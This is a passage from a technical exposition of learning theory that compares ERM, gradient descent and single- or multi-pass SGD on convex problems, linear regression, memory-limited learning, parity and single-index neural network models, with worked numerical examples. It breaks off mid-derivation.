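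(1,0,0), (1,1,0), (2,0,0), (2,1,0), (2,1,1), (2,2,0), (3,1,0), (3,1,1), (3,2,0), (3,2,1).

GD takes ten steps instead of three and ends at a distance of about 3.7 from 0 instead of 1.7. In general, GD can take on the order of d³ steps with d coordinates, and its distance from 0 is again of order η√T.

For T up to order d³, the resulting lower bound on the excess risk is of order

min(d/n, 1) · min(η√T, 1).

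With the usual step size 1/√T and T up to order n^(3/2), GD can therefore have an excess risk of order d/n + 1/√n, the same rate as the worst ERM. However, the explicit constant is very small. For Livni's 4-Lipschitz losses, the bound never exceeds about 7 × 10⁻⁶. One-pass SGD on such losses has a guarantee of 4/√n, which falls below that only when n exceeds about 300 billion. The theorem establishes how the error grows with d, T and n, but gives little information about its size on an ordinary dataset.

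### Every method that uses only the full gradient

Amir, Carmon and colleagues showed that momentum, added noise and better step-size rules do not help in the worst case. Any method that uses only the values and full gradients of the training risk needs order 1/ε⁴ steps to reach an excess risk of ε, unless the number of examples grows with the dimension. The result still holds if the oracle describes F_S completely in a small neighbourhood of the query, so second derivatives do not help either.

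With ε = 0.01 and constants ignored, such a method needs 100 million steps, whereas 10,000 steps bring the training risk within 0.01 of its minimum. In Nemirovski's construction, the method must find the minimiser one coordinate at a time. In this construction, the gradient contains the direction of the good solution from the first query, but slopes caused by chance features of the sample outweigh it. It needs a number of dimensions exponential in n, and it does not cover methods that compute gradients on individual examples, such as SGD and SVRG.

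A squared-length penalty does not reduce the number of steps GD needs, because stopping before GD is very close to the penalised minimiser can leave a large error. Amir and colleagues proved that, with the standard step sizes for strongly convex functions, the excess risk can be of order 1/(λ√T) + λ, where λ is the weight of the penalty and T is the number of steps. For n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, this expression is about 1 after 10,000 steps and about 0.02 after 100 million.

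Slow GD without an explicit penalty needs the same number of steps, but it does not implicitly apply one. Amir, Carmon and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any penalty, there are problems on which GD does not approach the penalised solution.

### Long training with tiny steps

If the steps are small enough, η√T is negligible, and only ηT/n remains to limit how long GD can safely run. Until recently, the known lower bounds showed that GD fails in this regime only after exponentially many steps. Burla and Livni obtained a much stronger result from their construction in which every ERM fails. In dimension 6n, and for ηT above √n, the excess risk of GD can be of order

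√(ηT/n^(3/2)),

up to a constant maximum. The first step writes the sample into the message part of w, and later steps slowly move the code part towards the corresponding bad codeword. The table compares this with the upper bound for n = 10,000, ignoring constants.

| ηT | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | no information |

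The two bounds agree at ηT = √n, the value used in the slow setting. They differ for larger ηT, and nobody knows whether GD can fail completely at ηT = n or only at ηT = n^(3/2).

Earlier work showed that the generalisation gap can reach order ηT/n even in one dimension, but only for GD without projection. Burla and Livni do not count this as a failure of GD. The gap becomes large only because w leaves every bounded set and the losses grow without limit, conditions under which no method could learn.

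Their lower bounds do not apply to smooth losses, for which the upper bound is also of order ηT/n. Livni lists as an open question how many examples GD needs once that term is a constant.

### A single pass can leave the training risk high

One-pass SGD uses each example once, and its guarantee rules out a high population risk. Koren, Livni and colleagues (2023) found in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that similar steering can instead leave one-pass SGD with a high training risk.

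In this problem, each feature equals 1 only rarely, say with probability 1/n². The loss on an example is the length of w measured over the features the example contains, plus small terms that record past examples and steer w. A new example almost never contains any of the features SGD has moved along, so the population risk stays close to 0. If there are enough features, then for each t some feature appears in all of the first t examples and in none of the later ones. After step t, the steering term moves w by η along this feature. This raises the loss on the examples SGD has already used, and no later example pushes the weight back.

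After n steps of size 1/√n, the loss on example i is about √((n − i)/n). The average of these losses, the training risk, is about 2/3, although the zero vector has a training risk of 0. The original construction needs more than 2ⁿ dimensions. Schliserman and colleagues reduced this to order n², up to logarithmic factors, and Vansover-Hager and colleagues reduced it to order n log n.

SGD can therefore miss the minimum training risk by a constant on such problems, so it is not even an approximate ERM. The best vector w⋆ is always an approximate ERM on average, which follows from the guarantee for regularised ERM. The expected population risk of regularised ERM is at least F(w⋆), and it exceeds the expected minimum of the training risk by at most √8/√n. Since the expected training risk of w⋆ equals F(w⋆), it is within about 0.028 of the expected minimum for n = 10,000.

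The result also rules out stability and uniform convergence as general explanations of why one-pass SGD works, because both would keep the generalisation gap small. Running SGD on a loss with a penalty of strength λ does not solve this problem. The gap can still be of order 1/(λ√n), so reducing it to order 1/√n would require λ to be at least of order 1, and a penalty that strong gives poor population risk.

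When the losses are not smooth, further passes in shuffled order can reduce the training risk more slowly than independent draws with replacement. For K ≥ 4 passes, Koren and colleagues prove a lower bound of order n^(−1/4)K^(−3/4) for shuffling with any step size, whereas independent draws achieve 1/√(nK). With n = 10,000 and K = 4, these are about 0.035 and 0.005, ignoring constants.

### The second pass

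By the end of the first pass, w can hold a record of all n examples, as it can after the first step of GD. Vansover-Hager and colleagues use this to make SGD overfit. In their construction, w stays close to 0 during the first pass and changes only by the tiny amounts that record the examples. When the second pass begins, the record determines a direction missing from every example. A steering term like Livni's moves w along that direction, so no example pushes w back.

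They prove that from the end of the second pass onwards, the excess risk can be of order

1/(ηT) + η√T,

up to a constant maximum, where T = nK is the total number of steps. This happens with probability at least 1/2, in whatever order each pass goes through the data. Stability gives an upper bound of the same order for up to n passes.

With n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the expected excess risk after one pass is at most 0.01. After two passes, η√T is about 1.4. If η is always 1/√n, η√T has this value for every n, so the excess risk after two passes may not shrink as n grows.

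The algebraic part of the one-pass proof still holds in the second pass. It shows that the average of the losses f(wₜ,zₜ), each evaluated just before the step on zₜ, is almost as low as the average loss of w⋆. But wₜ now depends on zₜ, so a low average no longer implies a low population risk.

A smaller step size helps only a little. The next table gives the worst-case excess risk for n = 10,000, ignoring constants. From the second pass on, the best step size is T^(−3/4).

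| Passes | η = 0.01 | Best step size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |

In the worst case, a learner that continues past the first pass therefore needs about n passes with tiny steps to regain the guarantee it had after one pass. These n passes take 100 million single-example gradients, which is still 10,000 times fewer than slow GD needs.

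As with Livni's theorem, the constants limit what the result implies for ordinary datasets. The construction has about 512n parameters, or 5 million for n = 10,000. For 34 passes or more, the explicit lower bound on the excess risk is at most about 0.00004. The one-pass guarantee for these 4-Lipschitz losses falls below that only when n exceeds about nine billion. For smaller n, the theorem does not prove that further passes do harm.

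Drawing examples at random with replacement delays the failure. After order n log n draws, SGD has probably seen every example, and Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove the same lower bound from about that point. With only n draws, Koren and colleagues show that the excess risk is still of order 1/√n if the output is a weighted average that favours the early points. In their proof, draw t behaves like a fresh example with probability 1 − (t − 1)/n and otherwise repeats an earlier draw. Enough draws are fresh for the one-pass argument to work with a larger constant. Neither theorem covers the range between n and n log n draws. It is also unknown how fast overfitting develops within the second pass of ordinary SGD.

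### Where repeated passes are safe

All these failures need losses with sharp corners, or corners rounded so slightly that the slope still changes very fast. For smooth losses, the stability bound ηT/n allows any number of passes if the step size is proportional to √n/T. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends this to heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum. With suitable step sizes, the excess risk is of order 1/√n over arbitrarily many passes, and of order 1/n if some vector has a population risk below 1/n. Steps of this size would not be safe for non-smooth losses, where η√T would be a constant after two passes.

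The failures also occur only when there are many parameters. GD with T = n and η = 1/√n brings the training risk to within order 1/√n of its minimum, so the upper bound for ERM, d/n + 1/√n up to logarithms, also applies to GD. With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, both terms are 0.01, so GD cannot do much worse than one-pass SGD, however sharp the corners are.

A learner that does not know whether extra passes could worsen its result can hold out some examples, as Kale and colleagues do in their multi-pass method, and keep the output of the first pass unless a later one does better on them. With m held-out examples, the comparison is accurate to order 1/√m, so the extra passes can do little harm beyond using more computing time.

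For linear predictors with bounded features, the generalisation gap is small at every w, so none of the constructions above applies. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether a second pass can be harmful in this setting. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) shows that, for linear regression, many passes can reach the minimax rate when a single pass does not.

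## Problems on which ERM matches or beats a single pass

The known failures of ERM and of repeated passes occur on problems constructed to make those methods fail. On many other convex problems, ERM is as accurate as one-pass SGD, and on some regression problems it needs only a hundredth as many examples.

### Linear predictors

Suppose each example consists of an input x of length at most B and a label y, and the loss is a ρ-Lipschitz function of the prediction w·x. The loss is then G-Lipschitz in w, with G = ρB. Under these assumptions, uniform convergence holds in any dimension. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Jin, 2017) attributes the resulting 1/√n rate to Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson. The usual proof measures how well the predictors can fit random signs.

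1. Let the average loss on a second, imaginary sample stand in for F. Exchanging an example with its counterpart in the other sample does not change any probabilities, so one can attach a random sign sᵢ to each example. This gives E[max_w (F(w) − F_S(w))] ≤ 2E[max_w (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢf(w,zᵢ)].
2. The loss changes at most ρ times as fast as the prediction. Replacing f(w,zᵢ) by ρw·xᵢ therefore cannot make the right-hand side smaller.
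3. The maximum of a linear function over the ball is R times the length of its gradient, which here is (ρ/n) Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ. The random signs make the cross terms average to zero, so the expected length of Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ is at most B√n.

The expected largest gap is therefore at most 2RG/√n. Since F_S(w⋆) equals F(w⋆) on average, the expected excess risk of ERM is also at most 2RG/√n, a bound twice as large as the guarantee for one-pass SGD. The coin problem also has a linear loss, so neither method can improve on the 1/√n rate in the worst case.

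The dimension drops out in the third step because each example acts on w only through one vector of bounded length. The problems on which ERM fails do not have this structure. Suppose there are 1,024 features and a new example contains 512 of them. In the missing-feature problem, a weight of 1 on a feature absent from the sample adds 1 to the loss on every new example that contains the feature. For a linear predictor whose inputs have length 1, the 512 nonzero entries are each about 0.044 if they are equal, so the same weight changes the prediction on a new example by at most about 0.044.

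Smooth losses allow faster rates. If F is also strongly convex with condition number κ, Zhang, Yang and Jin prove that the excess risk of ERM for linear predictors is at most of order κ/n, again in any dimension. This bound falls to order κ/n² if n is at least of order κ² and some predictor has a population risk of order 1/n or less, meaning it predicts the labels almost perfectly. They knew of no similar guarantee for stochastic approximation.

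### Few parameters and many examples

Now keep the dimension fixed and let n grow. Suppose that F is smooth and has positive curvature at its minimiser w⋆, which lies inside the allowed set. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of F at w⋆, and C the covariance matrix of the gradient ∇f(w⋆,z) on a random example. For large n, the ERM ŵ is close to w⋆, and the gradient of the training risk is nearly linear between the two points:

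0 = ∇F_S(ŵ) ≈ ∇F_S(w⋆) + H(ŵ − w⋆).

Hence ŵ − w⋆ ≈ −H⁻¹∇F_S(w⋆). The gradient on the right is an average of n independent vectors with mean zero, so its covariance is C/n. The ERM therefore has an approximately normal distribution around w⋆, with covariance

H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n,

and its expected excess risk is about V/n, where V is half the trace of H⁻¹C. In linear regression with the loss (w·x − y)²/2 and independent label noise of variance σ², C equals σ²H and V is dσ²/2. With d = 10, σ = 1 and n = 10,000, the excess risk is about 0.0005.

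David Ruppert, and independently Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky, showed that averaged SGD has the same limiting distribution. Near w⋆, the gradient at step t is roughly H(wₜ − w⋆) plus a noise term ξₜ. Rearranging the SGD update gives

H(wₜ − w⋆) ≈ (wₜ − wₜ₊₁)/ηₜ − ξₜ.

Averaging this over t largely cancels the first terms on the right and leaves w̄ − w⋆ ≈ −H⁻¹ times the average noise, which is the formula for ERM. The step sizes must shrink like t^(−γ) for some γ strictly between 1/2 and 1. If they shrink as fast as 1/t, dividing by ηₜ leaves a remainder as large as the noise term. If they shrink only like 1/√t, the points stay too far from w⋆ for the linear approximation to be accurate enough.

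John Duchi and Feng Ruan proved in *Asymptotic Optimality in Stochastic Optimization* (2016) that no method can do better near a given distribution P. A lower bound for P alone would be zero, because a method that ignores the data and always outputs the minimiser for P makes no error there. Their theorem therefore considers every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from P is at most c/n, which is too close to P to be reliably distinguished from it using n examples. Jiang and Pananjady, in *Instance-optimal stochastic convex optimization* (2026), state the result in terms of the expected squared distance between a method's output and the true minimiser. The largest value of this quantity over these distributions, multiplied by n, is at least the trace of H⁻¹CH⁻¹ in the limit of large n and then large c. Duchi and Ruan also cover minimisers on the boundary of the allowed set, where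 only movements along the boundary count.

Unlike the minimax error, this limit depends on the particular problem. Yang and Yuan (2026), in *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation*, show how much it can vary even for a linear objective. The learner picks a w from a convex set to maximise w·μ, where μ is an unknown mean, and ERM replaces μ with the mean of n samples. If the set is a disc, a small error in the direction of w reduces w·μ by an amount proportional to the square of the angle. The angle is of order 1/√n, so the loss is of order 1/n. If the set's boundary is more sharply curved than a disc's, the optimal rate can be as fast as 1/n². If the boundary is flat, a small error in direction can move w a long way, and the rate can be as slow as 1/√n. ERM attains all these rates when the data are Gaussian.

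With heavier tails, ERM may do worse than other estimators. Yang and Yuan give a case in which the loss grows with the fourth power of the error and the tails of the data shrink exponentially. Over all distributions with a divergence of order 1/n from the reference, the worst expected loss of ERM is of order 1/n, but cutting off extreme values before averaging reduces it to order 1/n². A rough calculation also gives 1/n for ERM. An outlier of size n has a probability of about e⁻ⁿ under the reference distribution, and a divergence of 1/n can raise this to about 1/n². The sample then contains such an outlier with probability about 1/n, and one outlier shifts the sample mean by a constant.

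### When the limit becomes accurate

These limits do not show how many examples are enough. Jiang and Pananjady give a two-parameter problem on which averaged SGD needs about a million examples before its errors begin to resemble the limiting distribution. The population risk has curvature ζ² = 20 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. Each example adds a random term of size ζ to the curvature, and this term produces gradient noise only where the two coordinates of w differ. They are equal at w⋆, so the term adds no noise there. The limiting covariance depends only on the noise at w⋆, and it is the identity matrix for every ζ. SGD starts at 0, where the coordinates are also equal, but the first moves faster because its curvature is larger. The two soon differ, and the term then adds noise to the gradients.

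ERM has a similar problem. The random curvature terms average to about ζ/√n in size, so with fewer than roughly ζ² examples they can cancel the true curvature of 1, and the training risk no longer has a minimum near w⋆. Jiang and Pananjady prove that no reasonable method can succeed with so few examples. Their method, VISOR, combines SGD with variance reduction. With slightly more examples than that, it comes within a constant of the limiting error, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with 200ζ² examples (4,000 for ζ² = 20), VISOR's errors had roughly the predicted distribution, while those of averaged SGD got worse as ζ increased.

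*Competing with the Empirical Risk Minimizer in a Single Pass* (Frostig, Ge and colleagues, 2014) gives an earlier method of this type, which adapts SVRG to a stream of examples.

1. Average the gradients of k fresh examples at the current snapshot w̃.
2. Take a random number of SVRG steps, at most m, with a new example for each step and the average from step 1 in place of the full gradient.
3. Use the last point as the next snapshot, multiply k by a constant b, and return to step 1.

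The method uses every example once and needs only enough memory for a few vectors. It is not a method for the usual noisy first-order oracle, as Frostig and colleagues point out, because it evaluates the gradient of each example in step 2 at both w and w̃. For least squares, they prove that the expected excess risk after n examples is at most

[(1 + 4/b)√(V/n) + √(Δ/(n/κ)ᵖ)]².

Here Δ is the excess risk at the starting point, and κ is the ratio of the largest curvature of any single example's loss to the smallest curvature of F. The first term is the ERM rate times a constant. The second is the remaining initial error, which vanishes quickly once n is well above κ. For other smooth losses, the constant also depends on how much the curvature of F varies, but it can still approach 1 if the curvature changes gradually enough.

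Frostig and colleagues describe the method as competitive with ERM once n is slightly larger than a constant times κ. Their theorem requires n to be at least b^(p²+6p)·κ, with b ≥ 3 and p ≥ 2. At the smallest n this allows, about 43 million times κ, the bound is still 5.4 times the ERM rate. They did not try to optimise the constants, so the method may do well at much smaller n, but the theorem does not prove it.

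### Least squares with many parameters

The limiting covariance is of little use when there are more parameters than examples. For linear regression, however, precise bounds exist even then. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the mean squares of the input along its principal directions, and let w⋆ᵢ be the true weight in direction i. Leaving out a factor of 1/2, the excess risk of w is

Σᵢ λᵢ(wᵢ − w⋆ᵢ)².

Each gradient step of size η multiplies the error in direction i by about 1 − ηλᵢ, so learning that direction takes about 1/(ηλᵢ) steps. SGD becomes unstable if η is much larger than 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …). A single pass takes only n steps, so it cannot learn directions in which λᵢ is much less than 1/n of the sum λ₁ + λ₂ + …. Ridge regression, which is regularised ERM with the squared loss, does not have this restriction.

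Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021) give a two-parameter example in *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems*. The data covariance has eigenvalues λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10⁻⁵, and the true weights are 0 and 10⁵. On a thousand examples, ridge regression with no penalty has an excess risk of order σ²/1,000. SGD needs on the order of 100,000 examples because it must learn the large weight from tiny gradients.

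When the λᵢ decrease more slowly, SGD does much better. If the inputs are Gaussian with λᵢ = i^(−α) and α ≤ 1, the number of parameters is at most proportional to n, and the signal is about as strong as the noise, then SGD needs at most about log² n times as many examples as the best-tuned ridge regression, or about 48 times as many when n = 1,000. If each input contains a single feature, SGD matches ridge regression up to a constant factor with the same number of examples.

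In other cases ridge regression needs almost the square of the number of examples that SGD needs. Suppose only the first direction matters and the others contribute a long, flat tail of small λᵢ. Ridge regression needs a strong penalty to keep noise out of the tail, but the penalty also shrinks the useful weight. The bounds of Zou and colleagues imply that even the best penalty gives an excess risk of at least order 1/√n. In SGD, the error in the first direction shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so a small step size is enough to learn it and adds little noise in the tail. SGD's excess risk is of order log² n/n.

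### Gradient descent compared with both

GD with early stopping avoids the weakness of ridge regression. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compare the two methods problem by problem. They assume that the true relationship is linear, that the signal is not much stronger than the noise, and that the inputs have light tails and independent components after rescaling. On every such problem, GD with a suitable stopping time has at most a constant times the excess risk of ridge regression, whatever the penalty. For a penalty of weight λ, stopping after 1/(ηλ) steps of size η usually achieves this. On some problems, GD's excess risk is smaller by a power of n.

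No such ordering holds between GD and one-pass SGD. Wu and colleagues construct a problem with d ≥ n² directions on which SGD has lower excess risk. The first direction has λ₁ = n^(−0.9) and a true weight of n^0.45, and each of the others has λᵢ = 1/d and a true weight of 0. GD's excess risk is at least of order n^(−0.2) for every stopping time, while SGD's is at most of order (log n)/n.

GD does badly because any two inputs are nearly perpendicular in the many small directions. GD can therefore fit part of each label with weights that affect no other example, and this leaves less error to correct the one useful weight. One-pass SGD can also fit an example this way, but this does not reduce the error on later examples, so they keep moving the useful weight.

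In a rough calculation for n = 10⁶ without label noise, GD run to convergence leaves about 20 per cent of the error in the useful weight, giving an excess risk of 0.04. One pass with step size 1 leaves about 2 per cent, giving an excess risk of 0.0003. The theorem assumes smaller, decaying steps, which would leave 87 per cent at this sample size, so the log n/n rate for those steps holds only for far larger n.

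GD can do much worse than one-pass SGD only when the spectrum has a long flat tail. If the eigenvalues λᵢ decrease quickly and without large gaps, GD is never worse by more than a constant factor. This covers every power law λᵢ = i^(−a) with a > 1.

### A power-law example

Let λᵢ = i⁻², let direction i contribute λᵢw⋆ᵢ² = i^(−1.5) to the signal, and let the label noise have variance 1. After T steps with a step size of about 1, a method has learned the first k = √T directions, those with λᵢ above 1/T. The unlearned directions contribute about 2/√k to the excess risk, and the noise in the learned ones contributes about k/n. The next table applies these two formulas to a million examples, ignoring other constants.

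| Passes | Directions learned | From unlearned directions | From noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.106 |

A single pass stops too early; a hundred passes halve its excess risk, but ten thousand overfit. In general, the excess risk is of order n^(−1/4) for one pass and n^(−1/3) for about n^(1/3) passes, and no method can improve on the second rate for problems of this type. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, simulated the same spectrum and measured exponents close to −0.25 and −0.33.

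The million examples already contain usable information about the first 10,000 directions, but one pass has too few steps to extract it. Extra passes provide more steps without adding information. SGD would need 100 million examples to learn 10,000 directions in a single pass.

*Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems* (Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach, 2018) had already shown that multiple passes are optimal on hard least-squares problems where a single pass is not, and that the best number of passes grows with n. A problem's difficulty depends on the λᵢ and on which directions carry the signal. If λᵢ is still i⁻² and the signal in direction i falls like i⁻³, most of the signal is in directions that SGD learns early, and one pass, GD and ridge regression all reach the optimal rate n^(−2/3), up to logarithms. If the signal falls like i⁻⁹, GD and one-pass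 SGD reach n^(−8/9), but ridge regression cannot do better than n^(−4/5) because its penalty shrinks the estimate too much even in the easiest directions.

### What another pass is worth

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* expresses the value of repetition as an exchange rate. If SGD makes K passes over n examples, the effective reuse rate is the factor by which the dataset would have to grow for one pass to do equally well. Each method uses its best constant step size. When F is strongly convex, the reuse rate is close to K as long as K is much smaller than log n, so a repeated example is then almost as good as a fresh one. For many more passes it levels off at

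(average λᵢ / smallest λᵢ) · (log n)/4.

If all the λᵢ are equal and n is a million, this is about 3.5, so SGD does no better with any number of passes over those million examples than with a single pass over 3.5 million.

The step size limits the accuracy of a single pass. The steps must be large enough to remove the initial error, but steps of that size leave an excess risk of order (log n)/n from the noise. With more passes the steps can be smaller, until the noise in the data themselves dominates and the excess risk reaches the ERM value of dσ²/(2n). Shrinking the steps during a single pass removes the log n factor, and further passes then reduce the excess risk by at most a factor of the order of the condition number.

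Rare features make repetition more valuable. In another model from the same work, each input contains a single feature, the frequencies follow a power law, and the labels have no noise. One example therefore determines its feature's weight exactly, but SGD needs many small steps to reach that weight if the feature's entry in the input is small. In this model, the reuse rate levels off at a power of n. For one choice of frequencies and entries, the exponent is 2/7 (0.279 in a simulation), which gives a reuse rate of about 50 for a million examples, ignoring constants.

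The order of the examples also matters. SGD with shuffled passes is the same as one-pass SGD if it stops after the first pass, and it approaches GD as the step size goes to zero, so with the best settings it is at least as good as either. Wu and colleagues point out that SGD that samples with replacement lacks this advantage, because in linear regression it is never better than GD. It is an open question whether shuffled passes can beat the better of GD and one-pass SGD, and whether there is a still better way to reuse data.

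### Learning with limited memory

ERM generally requires the learner to keep the data, or a summary of them, while one-pass SGD keeps only w. For linear regression with almost no noise, keeping so little in memory can increase the number of examples needed.

Suppose the inputs are d-dimensional Gaussian vectors with independent components of equal variance. Each example is then practically an exact linear equation for w⋆, and a learner that stores d of them can solve for w⋆. Sharan, Sidford and Valiant (2019), in *Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Linear Regression with Small Error*, show that d examples and order d² log(1/ε) bits of memory are enough to find w⋆ to within distance ε. With at most d²/4 bits of memory, every method needs at least order d log log(1/ε) examples, provided ε is small enough for the given d.

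A learner that keeps only w can adjust it after each example to fit that example exactly. This removes on average 1/d of the squared error, so reducing the error from 1 to ε takes about 2d log(1/ε) examples. For d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is about 28,000 examples instead of 1,000. Storing w at ordinary precision takes 64,000 bits, well below the limit of 250,000. Sharan and colleagues prove a much smaller increase in the number of examples, because log log(1/ε) grows so slowly that it is only about 5 even for ε = 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

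*Efficient Convex Optimization Requires Superlinear Memory* (2022) observes that each example gives an unbiased estimate of the population risk, so the lower bound also applies to convex optimisation with a noisy gradient oracle. The figure of d examples does not carry over in the same way, because it relies on solving linear equations, which is not a general method for convex functions.

The proof also depends on the noise being tiny. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) gives the noise range as ±2^(−d/5), which is about 10⁻⁶⁰ for d = 1,000. With ordinary label noise and many more examples than parameters, noise limits accuracy long before memory does. In that setting, SGD that averages the second half of its iterates attains the optimal rate for least squares while storing only a few vectors.

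When the memory is too small to hold even one vector of d numbers, a method may need many more examples. Jacob Steinhardt and Duchi studied regression in which only k of the d true weights are non-zero. For inputs with uncorrelated components, their method uses about b + k bits and needs about kd/(bε²) examples to reach an error of ε, up to logarithmic factors. It stores a compressed, approximate copy of all the weights and exact values for at most k of them. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, reducing b from 1,000 to 100 raises the number of examples needed from about 10,000 to 100,000.

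## Fresh and repeated data in neural networks

Given enough time, a learner can always minimise the training risk on stored data when the loss is convex, but this is not guaranteed for neural networks. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, 2021) recall that minimising training risk is NP-hard even for a network with two hidden units. A dataset may therefore determine the answer even though no efficient method can find it. Repeated data can then help in a way that has no counterpart in the convex theory, because a second step on the same example may compute something that the first step cannot.

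### Averages and parity

One way to study what efficient methods can find is to restrict them to averages. In the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, the learner submits a function q(x,y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. The oracle replies with any number within τ of the population average E[q(x,y)]. A learner with real examples can compute such an answer by averaging q over somewhat more than 1/τ² of them. Many methods need only these answers, including standard first-order methods for convex problems, as Feldman and Guzmán (2015) showed in *Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization*.

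Parity is the standard problem on which such methods fail. Each input is a list of d random bits, and the label y is 1 if an even number of the bits in a hidden subset of positions equal 1, and −1 otherwise. There are 2ᵈ possible subsets. The labels from any two subsets agree on exactly half the inputs, so their correlation is zero.

*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) presents a short lower-bound proof by Szörényi, which is even simpler for parity. Since y takes only two values, every query splits into a part that does not involve y and the average of g(x)y for some function g between −1 and 1. The squared correlations of g with all 2ᵈ parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities have a correlation with g larger than τ. A resisting oracle, like the one in Nemirovski's proof, can therefore always report zero correlation and rule out at most 1/τ² candidates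 per query. With d = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query eliminates at most a million of about 10³⁰ candidates, so the learner needs about 10²⁴ queries.

A learner that has the examples themselves, with no errors in the labels, can solve the problem easily. Suppose d = 3, and the input 110 has an odd number of ones in the hidden subset while 010 has an even number. The second position is then not in the subset. Adding the two inputs bit by bit, modulo 2, gives 100, which must also have an odd number of ones in the subset, so the first position is in it. Gaussian elimination does this systematically. For d = 100, it finds the subset from 110 random examples with probability above 99.9 per cent, using about a million bit operations.

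The lower bound assumes that the learner sees only averages with an error of up to τ, so it does not apply to elimination, which combines exact individual examples. However, errors in the labels quickly ruin elimination. If each label is wrong with probability 1/4, a formula in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* gives a probability of 0.4999995 that the sum of 20 labels is wrong, which makes the sum practically worthless. Reyzin reports that parity with noisy labels is widely believed to have no efficient algorithm.

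Elimination can process each example once, as it arrives, but it must store up to d equations of d bits each. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that every method with less than d²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) cites a result that even with a second pass over the examples, methods with much less than d^1.5 bits need a number of examples exponential in √d.

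Gradient methods can also escape the statistical-query bound, even on fresh data. Abbe and colleagues compare the batch size b with the precision ρ of the computed gradients. If b is well above log(d)/ρ², SGD can do no more than a statistical-query method. But if ρ is below 1/(8b), or 1/8,000 for a batch of 1,000, the averages are precise enough to reveal individual examples. SGD can then imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including elimination. The same holds for gradient descent on n stored examples, with n in place of b. The proof uses networks designed to carry out the chosen algorithm, so it does not show that an ordinary network would learn parity.

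### A target with one hidden direction

The clearest results for more ordinary networks concern single-index models. The input x consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the label is y = φ(θ·x), where θ is an unknown vector of length 1 and φ is the link function. The main task is to find θ. Order d examples are enough to determine θ, according to *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024), but SGD may need far more.

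The number of samples that online SGD needs depends on the information exponent k, which Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) introduced in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. For a single-index model with link function φ, k is the lowest nonzero degree that appears when φ is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials. After the constant, the first of these polynomials are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. Thus k is 1 for tanh, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z. A small change in φ can change k. For example, k is only 1 for z³, because z³ is the third polynomial plus 3z.

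Let m = w·θ be the overlap between θ and the learner's current vector w, also of length 1. A random w in d dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. Near m = 0, the population risk changes like mᵏ, so its slope is proportional to m^(k−1). For k = 3 and m = 0.01, that is about 0.0001. (The non-convex bounds on finding a small gradient do not capture this difficulty, since the population gradient is already tiny at the starting point.)

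A rough calculation shows what this means for one-pass SGD with step size η.

1. Over T steps, noise moves m by about η√T. This must stay below the initial overlap of 1/√d, so η can be at most about 1/√(dT).
2. The slope moves m by about ηT·m^(k−1) over the same steps. For the overlap to grow, this must be at least as large as m itself.
3. Putting m = 1/√d and the largest allowed η into the second condition gives T ≥ d^(k−1).

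Ben Arous and colleagues proved that this is the right order for k above 2, up to logarithmic factors, for SGD that keeps w on the unit sphere. SGD needs order d examples for k = 1 and order d log d for k = 2. With k = 3 and d = 10,000, one-pass SGD needs about 100 million examples, ignoring constants. It uses almost all of them to reach a noticeable overlap, and then order d more are enough to find θ accurately. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) gives a lower bound of about d^(k−1) steps for standard SGD, without the restriction to the sphere.

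### Two steps on the same batch

With squared loss, the only part of the gradient that depends on the label y is y multiplied by a function of x. One-pass SGD can therefore detect θ only through correlations between y and functions of x. For φ(z) = z³ − 3z, the simplest of these, the average of yx, is zero and so gives no information about θ.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, showed that a second step on the same batch changes this. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate the reason with a single neuron h(w·x) that starts at w = 0, keeping only the part of the gradient that contains y. Two steps on one example (x,y) give

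w₁ = ηh′(0)yx,

w₂ = w₁ + ηy·h′(w₁·x)x, with w₁·x = ηh′(0)‖x‖²y.

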